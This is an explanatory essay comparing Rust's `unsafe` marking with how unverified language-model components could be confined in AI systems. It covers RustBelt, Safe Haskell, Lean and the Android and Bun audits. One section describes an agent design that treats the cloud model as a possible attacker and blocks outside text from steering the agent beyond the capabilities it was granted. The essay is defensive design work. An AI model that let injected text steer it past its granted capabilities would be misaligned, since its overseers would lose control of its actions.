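# Can explicit marking of unverified components confine risk in AI systems?

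## What does it mean to mark a component as unverified?

The compiler for the programming language Rust, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that could corrupt memory. Some necessary code is beyond what the compiler can check, so programmers may include it if they mark it with the keyword `unsafe`. If the marked code is correct, the rest of the program is memory-safe too, and nobody has to search it for memory errors. AI systems now contain components that nobody knows how to check, such as language models that read documents, write code and operate other software. The question is whether developers can mark these components in the same way, state what the rest of the system needs from them, and keep a guarantee for everything outside the mark.

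### What the compiler checks

Rust's guarantee concerns undefined behaviour, a program fault after which the language sets no limits on what the program does. C, an older language, lacks Rust's checks, so a C program that tries to read the fourth item of a three-item list may return whatever bytes lie next in memory, crash, or seem to work for years. The compiler can make matters worse because it optimises code on the assumption that such a read never happens, and the effect may appear far from the mistake. The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* says that undefined behaviour gives the compiler "full rights to do arbitrarily bad things". If a Rust program calls even one C function that has undefined behaviour, the whole program loses its guarantees, including the parts written in Rust.

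Besides reading past the end of a list, the Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* lists data races (two threads accessing the same memory without coordination while at least one of them writes), references to memory that the program has already released, and true-or-false values stored as something other than 0 or 1. According to the page, the list is incomplete and no formal model yet defines what marked code may do. Even in Rust, then, the protected property is not precisely defined in every case.

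Most of the protection comes from rules about ownership. Every value has one owner, which releases the value's memory when it is finished. Other code can borrow the value through any number of read-only references or a single reference that permits changes, but not both at once. The compiler's borrow checker ensures that no reference outlives its value. According to *Unsafe in Rust*, an early survey of Rust code, these rules and a few other language features rule out null pointer errors, use of released memory, buffer overflows and reads of undefined values. Nearly all of the checking happens before the program runs. Looking up a list item by its position is an exception. The position is often unknown until the program runs, so an ordinary lookup tests it then and halts if it is too large.

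A checker of this kind has to reject programs it cannot verify, even if they are safe. Brown University's *Unsafe Rust*, a chapter from its edition of the standard Rust textbook, gives the example of a function that splits a list in two and returns both halves for modification. This is harmless because the halves do not overlap, but the borrow checker rejects the program for having two modifiable references to the same list. The `unsafe` keyword exists for such cases, and for code that has to access hardware directly or call C libraries that the Rust compiler cannot check.

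### The five operations

Inside an unsafe block the programmer may do five things that the compiler forbids elsewhere:

- follow a raw pointer, a bare memory address whose validity the compiler does not track;
- call a function that carries the `unsafe` mark;
- read or change a mutable static variable, which every thread in the program can reach;
- implement an unsafe trait (a trait is a named set of functions that a type supplies, and an unsafe one comes with conditions the compiler cannot check);
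- read a field of a union, a piece of memory that may hold any of several types with no record of which.

The textbook list of what Rust allows only in code marked unsafe has five entries. The current language reference, in the Rust Project's *Unsafety*, lists eight, adding certain calls to functions that need particular processor features, declarations of foreign functions, and a few special attributes.

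The keyword permits a short list of otherwise forbidden actions inside the block and changes nothing else, though people sometimes think it turns checking off. The borrow checker keeps running and checks ordinary references there as it does anywhere else.

### Creating an obligation and meeting it

Rust uses the `unsafe` keyword on both functions and blocks. An `unsafe` function works only under some condition that the compiler will not check, so whoever calls it must make that condition true. By marking a block `unsafe`, the programmer claims to have met the conditions for every operation inside. The Rust Project's *The unsafe keyword* calls unsafe blocks the "logical dual" of unsafe functions. In programming, a contract is a stated condition on inputs paired with a promise about outputs, and an unsafe function's contract includes a condition that the compiler cannot enforce.

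A lookup that skips its bounds test shows both jobs:

```rust
/// Safety: `i` must be smaller than `scores.len()`.
unsafe fn score_at(scores: &[u32], i: usize) -> u32 {
    // SAFETY: our caller has promised that `i` is in range.
    unsafe { *scores.get_unchecked(i) }
}

fn score_or_none(scores: &[u32], i: usize) -> Option<u32> {
    if i < scores.len() {
        // SAFETY: the line above tested `i`.
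        Some(unsafe { score_at(scores, i) })
    } else {
        None
    }
}
```

The function `score_at` fetches item `i` without testing the index, and its comment states the condition callers must meet. Calling it outside an unsafe block causes a compiler error. The function `score_or_none` calls `score_at` inside its own unsafe block, which is the programmer's claim that the condition holds. The claim is true because `score_or_none` tests the index first. Its callers can therefore pass any index, and at worst they get back "none".

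`score_or_none` is a safe interface, meaning a function that contains marked code but that checked code can call without further obligations. The programmer can build such a function with a run-time test or by relying on a property that the data structure always maintains. Alternatively, the programmer can mark the enclosing function `unsafe` too, as in `score_at`, which passes the obligation to its callers.

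How much the caller has to ensure depends on how much the types already guarantee. Google's *Getter example*, from a Rust course, writes the same lookup with a raw pointer instead of a list reference. The caller then has to ensure that the pointer leads to a valid array and that the index is in range. In `score_at`, the list type guarantees a valid pointer, so the caller only has to ensure that the index is in range.

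The conditions are written in English. According to the Rust Project's *Unsafe Rust*, programmers customarily write a comment beginning with the word SAFETY to explain what a caller must do or why an unsafe operation is acceptable, and the compiler does not read it. The quality of this documentation varies even in the standard library. *Is UNSAFE an Achilles' Heel?* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the documentation of 416 unsafe functions there and sorted their conditions into 19 safety properties. It also compared the entries for seven functions whose misuse can leave two owners for the same memory, and found that only one explicitly named the likely result, a double release. *KaPilot* (2026) uses a language model to help turn such conditions into specifications for Kani, a verification tool for Rust.

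### Soundness and the trusted base

An interface is sound if no checked caller can use it to break the guarantee, and unsound if some checked caller can. *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis* (2025) puts the definition in symbols. In slightly simplified form, a safe function $f$ is sound if and only if

$$\forall P:\ (P \text{ contains no unsafe code and } P \text{ calls } f) \Rightarrow P \text{ has no undefined behaviour.}$$

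Here $P$ ranges over whole programs, and any other safe interfaces that $P$ uses must be sound as well.

The "for all" makes this standard demanding because it covers programs that nobody has written yet. An unsound function is therefore a defect even if every existing program calls it correctly, as *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) states explicitly. Testing can show that a function is unsound but not that it is sound, because a test suite tries only some of the possible callers. An unsound function may also run without crashing. For example, it may return a reference to memory that no longer exists, and *UnsafeChecker* (2026) notes that the fault can then appear later in the caller.

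Changing `<` to `<=` in the index test of `score_or_none` would make the function unsound, as the Rust Project's *Working with Unsafe* shows with a similar function. A three-item list has positions 0, 1 and 2, so index 3 would pass the test and the lookup would read past the end. The changed line is outside the unsafe block, in code that the compiler checks and accepts. Because a correct unsafe block can depend on ordinary code nearby, the Rust Project treats the module (a group of functions and data with its own private parts), rather than the block, as the reliable boundary.

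*We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* (Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers can't tell a safe interface over marked code from a function with no marked code unless they read the source. This is convenient for building large programs, but it also means that every caller relies on marked code the programmer may not know about.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For a Rust program, this includes the code marked `unsafe` in the program and all its libraries, the runtime, and the compiler, whose final stage is a large C++ program called LLVM. Newcomers often ask whether `unsafe` defeats the purpose of the language. Klabnik argues in *Does unsafe undermine Rust's guarantees?* that it does not, starting from the difference between a language and its implementation. Any safe language runs on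 an implementation that somebody has to trust. The `unsafe` keyword at least lets programmers find part of what they are trusting by searching for it.

Checked code has to trust the marked code it calls, but marked code must not trust arbitrary checked code. The Rust Project's *How Safe and Unsafe Interact* illustrates this with a sorted map from the standard library, which contains marked code and orders its entries with a comparison function that the user supplies. If that function contradicts itself, the map may misbehave, but it must never cause undefined behaviour. The map does rely on integers working properly, since that means trusting one known implementation, while trusting the comparison would mean trusting everyone who will ever write one.

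### Learned modules

A learned module, such as a neural network or language model, is a component whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Its developers choose a structure and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and those numbers determine what the module does. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, said in an interview with Duo that training produces a machine that does the task, but "we still don't know how".

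The condition for `score_at` fits on one line, and a reader can work out from the code that the function behaves correctly whenever the condition holds. But for a language model that summarises contracts, nobody has an exact statement of what counts as a correct summary, and nobody can work out from the model's weights that it will produce one. Developers measure its performance on samples instead. A report on machine learning in safety-critical settings by the New Lines Institute (2026), a foreign policy think tank, has a chapter headed "Benchmark Improvements Without Guarantees".

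### The analogy, part by part

Rust's scheme has five parts that an AI version would need to reproduce: a marker, an obligation, an interface, a guarantee and a reviewer. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that has most of them. It is designed for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The agent writes its intended actions as a program in the language Scala, and the compiler checks the program before anything runs.

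The marker carries over to AI systems, but a designer has to create the distinction it depends on. Rust's compiler can require the keyword because it recognises the restricted operations wherever they occur, whereas an ordinary compiler cannot distinguish a call to a language model from any other function call or network request. In the Scala system, agent code can access only global functions that are themselves safe, and a library author can exempt a module from the checks with the annotation `@assumeSafe`. The author must then argue that the exemption is harmless. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache of earlier results, which uses memory the compiler cannot track but has no effect observable from outside.

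Only some obligations in an AI system resemble Rust's. The Scala system includes a function that sends text to a second language model and returns the reply. The compiler can confirm that this function holds no capability, an unforgeable program value that code must hold to perform a given effect, such as writing a file. It cannot confirm that the service behind the function retains nothing from one query when it answers the next, so whoever runs the service has to ensure that. Like Rust's obligations, this one is short and an engineer can meet it, but it concerns the system around the model. An obligation about the model's own behaviour would have to say that the summary will be faithful whenever the input satisfies some condition, and nobody knows what to write for the condition. A programmer calling a summariser therefore has no way to make its requirement true, as one calling `score_at`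 can.

The interface's form is easy to copy for a learned module, but its content is harder. The function takes text and returns text, and its types specify what else it may access. In `score_or_none`, a single comparison beforehand excludes every bad case. No known test of a document excludes every bad summary, so the code around a learned module has to act after the module runs, by checking or overriding its output or by limiting what that output can influence. Runtime monitors override the output, and labels on data track its influence.

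Rust's designers set one narrow guarantee for every program. A program that deadlocks, leaks memory or deletes the production database still counts as safe. AI systems have no standard guarantee of this kind, so a designer has to choose a property precise enough for a tool to check. Odersky and colleagues chose two: classified data must not reach an unauthorised destination, and text from outside must not lead the agent to actions beyond the capabilities it was given.

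The designer must also decide whether the guarantee depends on the model, because "marked as unverified" can mean either that the guarantee relies on an unchecked component or that it holds whatever the component does. The Scala system has language models of both kinds. It trusts an optional local model that processes classified text, alongside the compiler and the runtime. It does not trust the cloud-hosted model that drives the agent, and the design allows for that model being an attacker. The local model is like a Rust unsafe block in that the guarantee fails if the trust is misplaced, so defending the guarantee requires evidence about the model. The cloud model is more like the user's comparison function in the sorted map. It may produce nonsense and the guarantee is supposed to hold anyway, so the evidence needed is about everything around the model.

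The reviewer has the least obvious counterpart in an AI system. In Rust, a person reads the marked code and its SAFETY comment and decides whether the argument works. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* lets contributors use language models under conditions, but the project's guide for compiler developers bars model-written code that affects soundness, which covers almost all of the compiler. The guide tells reviewers to close such a submission unless the author is a project member with experience in the area, and it requires humans to write every SAFETY comment. A reviewer of a learned module has no comparable argument to read. The module is a file of numbers, and the evidence that comes with it is a set of test results, which cover only some inputs, while soundness would require all of them. The reviewer can still read the ordinary code around the module.

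## When does a guarantee stay local?

In `score_or_none`, the faulty index test was one line above the unsafe block it broke, so anyone reviewing the block would probably notice it. The fault can also be much further away. Jung (2016), in *The Scope of Unsafe*, describes an ordinary function that compiles but makes an unsafe block elsewhere read invalid memory, so a reviewer also has to read code outside the block.

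### A safe function that breaks an unsafe block

A growable array keeps its items in a block of memory that usually has some spare room, so that adding an item is fast. It records where the block starts, how many items would fit and how many it holds now. Here is a cut-down version:

```rust
mod growable {
    pub struct GrowList {
        start: *mut u32,  // address of the memory block
        capacity: usize,  // how many items would fit
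        len: usize,       // how many items it holds now
    }

    impl GrowList {
        pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<u32> {
            if i < self.len {
                // SAFETY: the first `len` slots hold items.
                Some(unsafe { *self.start.add(i) })
            } else {
                None
            }
        }

        pub fn skip_ahead(&mut self) {
            self.len += 2;
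        }
    }
}
```

Suppose the list has room for four items and holds three. `get(3)` correctly returns "none". After one call to `skip_ahead`, `len` is 5. Now `get(3)` reads an unfilled slot, and `get(4)` reads past the end of the block. Both are undefined behaviour. The compiler accepts `skip_ahead` because it only adds 2 to a number. The call to `get` that causes the undefined behaviour may come much later, from another part of the program.

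`get` cannot guard against a wrong value in the field it relies on. The Rust Project makes this point about a similar function that changes an array's capacity. The array's code has to rely on the capacity field because it has nothing to check the value against.

Jung accepts that without the unsafe block a wrong `len` would just be a wrong number, but doesn't think blaming the block helps, because a programmer fixing the bug would delete `skip_ahead` and leave `get` alone. Jung also defines a second type with the same fields and the same length-changing function, but no unsafe code that relies on them, so the function is harmless there. The compiler cannot tell the two types apart, because they differ only in an invariant, a rule the programmer has in mind, which here is that the first `len` slots always hold items.

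A reviewer therefore has to read every function that can change `len`. The three fields are private, so Rust's compiler rejects any code outside the module that tries to access them, and the reviewer only has to check the module. If the fields were public, any code in the program could do what `skip_ahead` does, and a safety proof would have to cover the whole program. According to Jung, even some academic researchers had missed this and argued that it was enough to check only the functions containing unsafe code.

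### What RustBelt proves

This shows a reviewer where to look, but not exactly what to establish there. Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018) worked that out in *RustBelt* and proved that establishing it is sufficient. They checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The usual way to prove a language safe is to list all its typing rules and show that programs obeying them never go wrong. This fails for Rust because libraries with marked code do things the rules forbid, and programmers keep writing more of these libraries. RustBelt instead defines the meaning of each type as a condition on the values and behaviours the type permits. Code has the type if it behaves as the condition requires, however the programmer wrote it.

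For Rust's true-or-false type the condition is short. If $v$ is the list of values stored, then

$$[\![\text{bool}]\!](v) \;:=\; v = [\text{true}] \ \lor\ v = [\text{false}].$$

For the growable array, with start address $s$, capacity $c$ and length $n$, it would be roughly

$$[\![\text{GrowList}]\!](s, c, n) \;:=\; n \le c \ \text{ and the list owns } c \text{ slots from } s, \text{ the first } n \text{ holding integers.}$$

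A function satisfies its type if, whenever its arguments meet their conditions, it runs without undefined behaviour and the values it leaves also meet their conditions. `skip_ahead` does not satisfy its type, because it can start with $n = 3$ and $c = 4$, which is allowed, and finish with $n = 5$, which is not. You can find this fault without looking at `get` or at any caller.

Jung and colleagues write their conditions in separation logic, in which saying that a value "owns" a piece of memory also claims exclusive use of it, so two valid lists can never overlap. A condition can also depend on which thread holds the value. If it doesn't, the type is safe to hand to another thread. Library developers can choose what a shared reference to their type permits. A shared reference to a plain number permits only reading, while one to a `Mutex`, a lock that admits one thread at a time, also permits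 changes by whichever thread holds the lock.

The proof has three parts:

- For every typing rule, Jung and colleagues proved that if the pieces of a program meet their conditions, so does the result of combining them. Code that passes the type checker therefore meets its condition automatically.
- They proved that a complete program that meets its condition never makes an invalid memory access and never has a data race.
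- For each library with marked code, somebody has to prove separately that its public functions meet the conditions their types impose. Jung and colleagues did this for versions of several widely used libraries, including locks, reference-counted pointers and the function that starts a thread.

Let $L_1, \dots, L_k$ be the libraries with marked code, $T_1, \dots, T_k$ their interfaces and $P$ the rest of the program. In simplified notation, the combined result is

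$$\frac{\models L_1 : T_1 \quad \cdots \quad \models L_k : T_k \qquad\quad T_1, \dots, T_k \vdash P}{P \text{ running with } L_1, \dots, L_k \text{ has no undefined behaviour}}$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that the type checker accepts $P$ when it knows only the interfaces. The symbol $\models$ means that a library behaves as its interface requires. The rule means that the program is safe to run if all the code the type checker has not accepted is in libraries that meet their conditions. Each library appears in only one statement above the line. This makes the guarantee local, meaning that anyone who rewrites $L_2$ behind the same interface needs only one new proof, about $L_2$, and everything already established about $P$ and the other libraries still holds.

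The theorem has several premises:

- The type checker has accepted everything outside the libraries with marked code.
- Every such library meets its condition, and all the proofs use the same meanings for the types.
- The program is written in λRust, a small language that Jung and colleagues designed to capture the core of Rust. It omits some features that real libraries use, including faster and weaker forms of synchronisation between threads, recovery after a crash, and the automatic destruction of values.
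- The tools work, including Coq and the compiler, which has bugs of its own.

A real failure in Rust shows why shared meanings are needed. Rust once had a library for starting threads that borrowed data from their parent. It gave the parent a guard object, and destroying the guard made the parent wait until the thread had finished. But Rust's reference-counted pointers let a program build a loop of objects that it never destroys. If the guard ended up in such a loop, the parent would not wait for the thread, which could go on using data that the parent had released. Each library looked safe on its own, but the thread library relied on guards always being destroyed, which Rust's types do not guarantee. RustBelt's model allows for guards that a program never destroys, so an attempt to prove the thread library correct would have failed. Jung and colleagues note that an earlier tool, which tested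 one library at a time, could not find such bugs.

Because the theorem is restricted to λRust, it does not cover the standard library that programmers run. For example, Jung and colleagues verified a simple lock they wrote themselves, while Rust's own lock used the operating system's. But the model was close enough to the real library to expose an unknown bug in it. Rust allowed several threads to share a lock's guard even when the lock held a type of data that only one thread at a time can safely use, so checked code could cause a data race.

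### Marks that stop and marks that spread

In RustBelt, a proof about a library lets the rest of the program ignore the marked code inside it. Everyday Rust requires no such proof. The mark stops at the first function whose author leaves `unsafe` off the signature, and the compiler does not check that the function is safe for every caller. Someone who calls an unmarked function can conclude that whoever wrote any marked code underneath believes it is safe for every caller. The signature does not show who wrote that code or whether anybody checked their reasoning.

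Haskell, another programming language, has a version of this that tracks who is vouching. Its types record whether a function has side effects, and a function without them should always return the same result for the same input. The library function `unsafePerformIO` breaks this rule by running an action, such as reading the clock, and returning the result as an ordinary value. *Safe Haskell* (Terei, Mazières and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a function `f` that uses it to add the current time to its argument. Computing `f 3` once and doubling it always gives an even number, but `f 3 + f 3` may be odd, even though the two are supposed to be interchangeable in Haskell.

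Their extension to the language puts every module into one of three grades:

- **Safe**: the compiler has checked that the module uses no loopholes and imports only trusted modules.
- **Trustworthy**: the module may use loopholes, but its author claims that nobody can misuse what it exports.
- **Unsafe**: everything else. Safe modules cannot import these.

A Trustworthy module does the same job as a Rust module with a safe interface, and the idea goes back at least to Modula-3, a research language from the 1980s. Safe Haskell adds an optional setting under which the compiler accepts a Trustworthy module only if the person compiling the program has listed its package as trusted. The rule also applies to indirect imports. Safe modules need no listing, whoever wrote them. An author can also decline to vouch for a particular import, and the compiler must then check separately that the import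 is trusted.

With the setting on, a reader can conclude that the guarantee rests on the compiler and a known list of packages. That list can cover a lot of code. Terei and colleagues had to mark 66% of the modules in Haskell's base library Trustworthy. The compiler could class 27% of the more than 14,000 modules in the public package collection as Safe without changes. The setting is off by default because a package might otherwise compile on one person's machine and fail on another's, according to GHC's *Safe Haskell*, the current guide to the main Haskell compiler. With the setting off, the compiler accepts any author's claim that a module is trustworthy, much as in Rust.

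Lean, a proof assistant like Coq, works differently. A mathematician who wants to postpone part of a proof can write `sorry` in its place:

```lean
theorem helper (a b : Nat) : a ≤ b ∨ b + 1 ≤ a := by
  sorry

theorem result (a : Nat) : a ≤ 2 ∨ 3 ≤ a :=
  helper a 2

#print axioms result   -- the list includes sorryAx
```

Lean accepts `result` even though `helper` has no proof. This surprised rzeta0 (2024), a newcomer to Lean's discussion forum, who wondered in *does lean use the proof of a lemma when applying it?* how anyone could know that a large proof did not rest on an unproved lemma. Other users explained that Lean looks only at a lemma's statement when applying it. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, and tracks the axioms behind each theorem. Kevin Buzzard, in a reply, called `sorry` "viral". The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem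 depends on, including those that come in through other theorems.

It is easy to miss that a theorem depends on an unfinished proof unless you ask Lean to list the axioms the theorem uses. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the editor shows double blue check marks beside a theorem even when something it depends on contains `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. The check marks show only that the theorem follows from whatever the file and its imports declare. If the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, no proof is missing at any depth, provided the imported libraries were written honestly. Neither check shows that the formal statement means what its author intended.

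`result` will carry the `sorry` mark until Lean has checked a proof of `helper`, however sure a mathematician is that `helper` is true. This strictness makes sense because a false lemma affects a proof roughly as undefined behaviour affects a program. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* includes a short example that assumes one false statement and proves that 2 equals 5.

A spreading mark can also be uninformative. `sorryAx` appears once in a theorem's list of axioms whether the theorem depends on one trivial unproved lemma or fifty hard ones. Lean's developers have made a related mark more precise. Some proofs rely on the result of running compiled code, which Lean's small core checker does not verify. Until version 4.28, these proofs all shared one axiom, in effect an assumption that the compiler is trustworthy. Since version 4.29, each such computation has had its own axiom, so a reader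 can see which unverified results a theorem depends on.

The record is reliable only if the program that keeps it is reliable. Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean builds them, and a malicious file can add a theorem that the core checker has not verified. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. It recommends checking them with a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment, compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, and can recheck the proof with several independently written checkers.

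Lean's rule would not make sense for Rust. Rust's standard library contains marked code, so nearly every program would carry the mark and programmers would learn nothing from it. Stopping a mark at an interface makes sense when somebody can judge what is behind it. When nobody can, as with a language model's summary, a mark that spreads at least records what the summary has influenced.

### What locality requires

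RustBelt and these three languages suggest that a guarantee stays local when the property is stated, the interface is complete, the boundary is enforced, and someone can meet the obligation.

The property to be guaranteed has to be defined before code is marked, because whether code needs a mark depends on what it could break. Rust's *Improving Unsafe Code Documentation in the Rust Standard Library*, a project goal for 2026, gives the example of a type that holds a number and a function that builds a value of that type from any input without checking it. If the number must be even, the function must be `unsafe`, because a careless caller could pass an odd one. If any number is allowed, the same function is safe. As Tiffany and colleagues point out, sound marked code in Rust may break other properties that programmers rely on. Similarly, a module graded Safe in Safe Haskell may still delete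 all the user's files, because the grade covers types and not which files a program should touch.

A complete interface states everything that callers must ensure. The Rust project goal reports that some unsafe functions in the standard library still have missing or incomplete safety conditions. Gaps can arise when one function calls another that requires, for example, an address to be both readable and correctly aligned. If the calling function ensures only that the address is readable and doesn't document the alignment requirement, someone who follows its documentation exactly can cause undefined behaviour.

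The boundary has to hold against code written to get around it. Terei and colleagues show this with a list that accepts only items above a fixed minimum. Its module exported no way to add a smaller item, but a Haskell extension that copies behaviour from one type to another allowed outside code to build a list with a minimum of 1 that contained −5 and 0. Modules graded Safe still cannot use that extension. Such a boundary matters for running code from strangers, one of Safe Haskell's aims. For example, an application can give a plugin one function to read files and another to write them, both of which check the file's path first. The restriction works only if the plugin cannot reach the general file operations underneath. Code written by an AI agent would need the same kind of boundary.

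Finally, someone must be able to show that the marked code meets its obligation. Jung and colleagues did this with machine-checked proofs, but ordinary practice is looser. For *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024), McCormack, Dougan and colleagues interviewed 19 developers who regularly worked with marked code and surveyed another 160. The developers tried to keep marked code short, documented and behind safe interfaces, but they rarely audited the libraries they depended on, and they justified their own decisions with ad hoc reasoning. Many had tried Miri, an interpreter that can detect undefined behaviour while a program runs, but its slowness and missing features put most of them off using it again.

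In everyday Rust, a competent person could usually make the argument, and often somebody has made a rough version. A learned module comes with no such argument, so a local guarantee has to rest on the code around it, which people can sometimes prove correct.

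## How much code ends up marked, and does marking help people check it?

Developers can carefully read all the marked code in a program if there is only a little of it, but marks that are everywhere don't help them decide where to look. Figures for the use of Rust's `unsafe` keyword range from 4% to 73%, mostly because they measure different things.

### Lines, packages and dependency trees

Rust programmers share code in packages called crates, mostly through a public collection, crates.io. For *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (2020), Evans, Campbell and Soffa were able to compile and analyse 15,097 of the 18,478 crates registered there in September 2018. They found the `unsafe` keyword in 29.4% of those they analysed. The share was 52.5% among 473 of the most downloaded crates, and they attributed this to popular crates doing more performance tuning and more work with C libraries.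 Over 90% of crates had fewer than ten unsafe blocks.

Crates also use other crates, twelve on average in this sample. Evans and colleagues therefore sorted the crates by where the marked code was:

| | Marked code in dependencies | None in dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Marked code in the crate itself | 23% | 12% |
| None in the crate itself | 38% | 27% |

Only 27% had no marked code anywhere, so the other 73% relied on somebody's safety argument, and more than half of those had no marks of their own. (The top row adds up to 35%, somewhat more than the 29.4% in the direct count.)

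A crate can depend on another without calling the marked code inside it. To allow for this, Evans and colleagues started from every function with an unsafe block and traced its direct and indirect callers across crates. The compiler sometimes cannot tell in advance which function a call will reach, so they ran the analysis once assuming that all such calls reach marked code and once assuming that none do. Between 46% and 55% of crates had at least one function that might run marked code.

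These figures leave out the standard library, whose unmarked functions Evans and colleagues treated as safe. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues counted 33,955 functions in an October 2025 snapshot of the library. About 7,500 were marked `unsafe`, and another 3,000 were safe to call but had marked code inside.

The same marked code can look rare or universal depending on the unit counted. Suppose ten crates have 1,000 lines each, one of them contains 40 marked lines, and the other nine all use that crate. Then 0.4% of the lines are marked and 10% of the crates contain marked lines, but all ten crates depend on them. The share of lines roughly indicates how much code needs review, but it is an underestimate, because a reviewer of the growable array had to read the whole module. The share of crates shows how many authors had to make a safety argument, and the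 share of dependency trees shows how many programs rely on one.

The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* gives a later count, from May 2024. Of about 127,000 crates with significant code, 24,362 (19.11%) used the unsafe keyword, and 34.35% called directly into another crate that used it. The second figure excludes indirect calls, so it is not comparable with the earlier figures for whole dependency trees. The share using the keyword may have fallen from 29% to 19% without programmers becoming more careful, because the collection had grown roughly eightfold and Evans and colleagues had included only crates they could compile. When they recounted the popular crates after ten months, 82% had the same number of unsafe blocks, 10% had more and 8% had fewer.

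The two counts also differ on what marked code is for. According to the Rust Foundation, most uses are calls into code in other languages, such as C. Evans and colleagues found that only 22.5% of calls to unsafe functions went to C, while 65% went to other Rust functions. This matters because a call to a C library needs a mark however good Rust's compiler becomes, but better tools or more patient programmers might remove some of the other marks.

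The ecosystem-wide evidence on lines of code is weaker. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, Davidoff (2026) recalls a 2020 scan in which 95% of the code on crates.io was safe Rust. Davidoff says Astrauskas and colleagues got the same number while writing *How do programmers use unsafe Rust?* (2020), but left it out because they weren't confident in their method. Davidoff calls the 2020 scan "rather crude" but finds the agreement encouraging.

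All of these counts are out of date. More recent figures come from individual codebases, and those for Android and Bun differ greatly.

### Android's near miss

According to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google's Android operating system contained about 5 million lines of Rust by November 2025, with about 4% of the code inside unsafe blocks. The team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that Rust code, a bug that let the image-decoding library CrabbyAVIF write past the end of a buffer. Engineers fixed the bug before any public release and gave it an official vulnerability number, CVE-2025-48530, so that the patch would get priority. Android's default memory allocator had also surrounded the buffer with guard pages, stretches of memory that crash a program as soon as it touches them. This made the bug impossible to exploit on devices with that allocator.

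One vulnerability in 5 million lines is 0.2 per million, compared with Android's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Vander Stoep describes this as a more than thousandfold reduction, and the ratio of the two figures is 5,000.

A rate based on one event is very uncertain. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the ends of a 95% interval for the expected number, $\mu_L$ and $\mu_U$, satisfy

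$$1 - e^{-\mu_L} = 0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-\mu_U}(1 + \mu_U) = 0.025.$$

The solutions are about 0.025 and 5.6 events, or 0.005 and 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines. Even at the higher rate, the Rust code would have about 900 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than the C and C++ code, so chance alone does little to weaken the claim.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that people have had far longer to find vulnerabilities in Android's C and C++ than in its Rust, most of which is only a few years old. If they have found a tenth of the vulnerabilities in the Rust code, the true density is 2 per million lines and the gain is 500-fold; if a hundredth, the gain is 50-fold. Android's developers also chose which components to write in Rust, so the two bodies of code may differ in what they do as well as in age. The gain is still large after allowing for all this, but the evidence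 doesn't support a figure as precise as "a thousandfold".

Comparing public vulnerability databases instead introduces a bias in the opposite direction. In *What constitutes a vulnerability?*, without.boats complains that every database entry they know of for Rust or a Rust library describes a function that a programmer could misuse from safe code, whether or not any program did. C's standard function for copying text overruns its destination whenever the caller makes the destination too small, but nobody files a vulnerability against the function for that. In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) also warns that raw totals mislead because the two communities treat potential memory faults differently. This objection hardly affects Android's near miss, which was an actual overflow in a real program.

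In the Android figures, marked code makes up 4 per cent of 5 million lines, or 200,000 lines. At the vulnerability density of C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but the team knew of one. The same age problem applies, but the gap is so wide that marked Rust is unlikely to be as dangerous per line as C. Vander Stoep does not know why, but suggests three contributing factors: most of the compiler's checks still run inside unsafe blocks, safe interfaces let programmers reason about a small area at a time, and reviewers look harder at marked code.

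The Android data don't show which of these explanations is right. Reviews of Rust changes took about 25% less time than reviews of C++ changes, and developers reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. This could be because reviewers focused on the marked code, but the figures would look much the same if the compiler had caught more mistakes before review. The figures are also averages over all Rust changes, with and without marked code.

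### Thirteen thousand marks in Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and then ported it to Rust. In May 2026, before releasing the port, they published an AI-generated audit that lists 13,365 unsafe blocks (Bun, 2026). Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

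According to the audit, developers could rewrite about 9,300 of the marked blocks as safe code, and about 4,000 would have to stay. Performance, habits carried over from Zig and calls to other languages accounted for two-thirds of the total. Most of the marks left over from Zig were replaceable, but most of those around foreign calls had to stay behind a wrapper. The audit counted a mark as replaceable only if safe code could no longer cause undefined behaviour in a released build, so wrapping the block in a function that hid the problem did not qualify.

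These figures are estimates. For the largest groups, two classifiers independently judged individual blocks, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements by looking at the code. The figures for the smaller groups are rougher. But anyone can reproduce the total of 13,365, because it comes from a single text search. Such an inventory was impossible for the Zig version because Zig has no equivalent keyword.

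The audit also lists ordinary functions that look safe to callers but reportedly are not, and gives a sequence of calls that should trigger each fault. The first step in its plan is to repair these functions, which does not change the number of unsafe blocks. A team that used that number to measure safety would have no reason to make these repairs first.

Android and Bun aren't directly comparable. A port that follows the original closely inherits its use of memory, while a component designed in Rust from the start can avoid much of it. How closely the code is tied to a C library also affects how much of it is marked, as the audit notes when it compares Bun with other JavaScript runtimes. Still, the two cases show how much depends on the programmers, because Rust requires a mark for certain operations but doesn't limit how often programmers use them.

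### Do people read what is marked?

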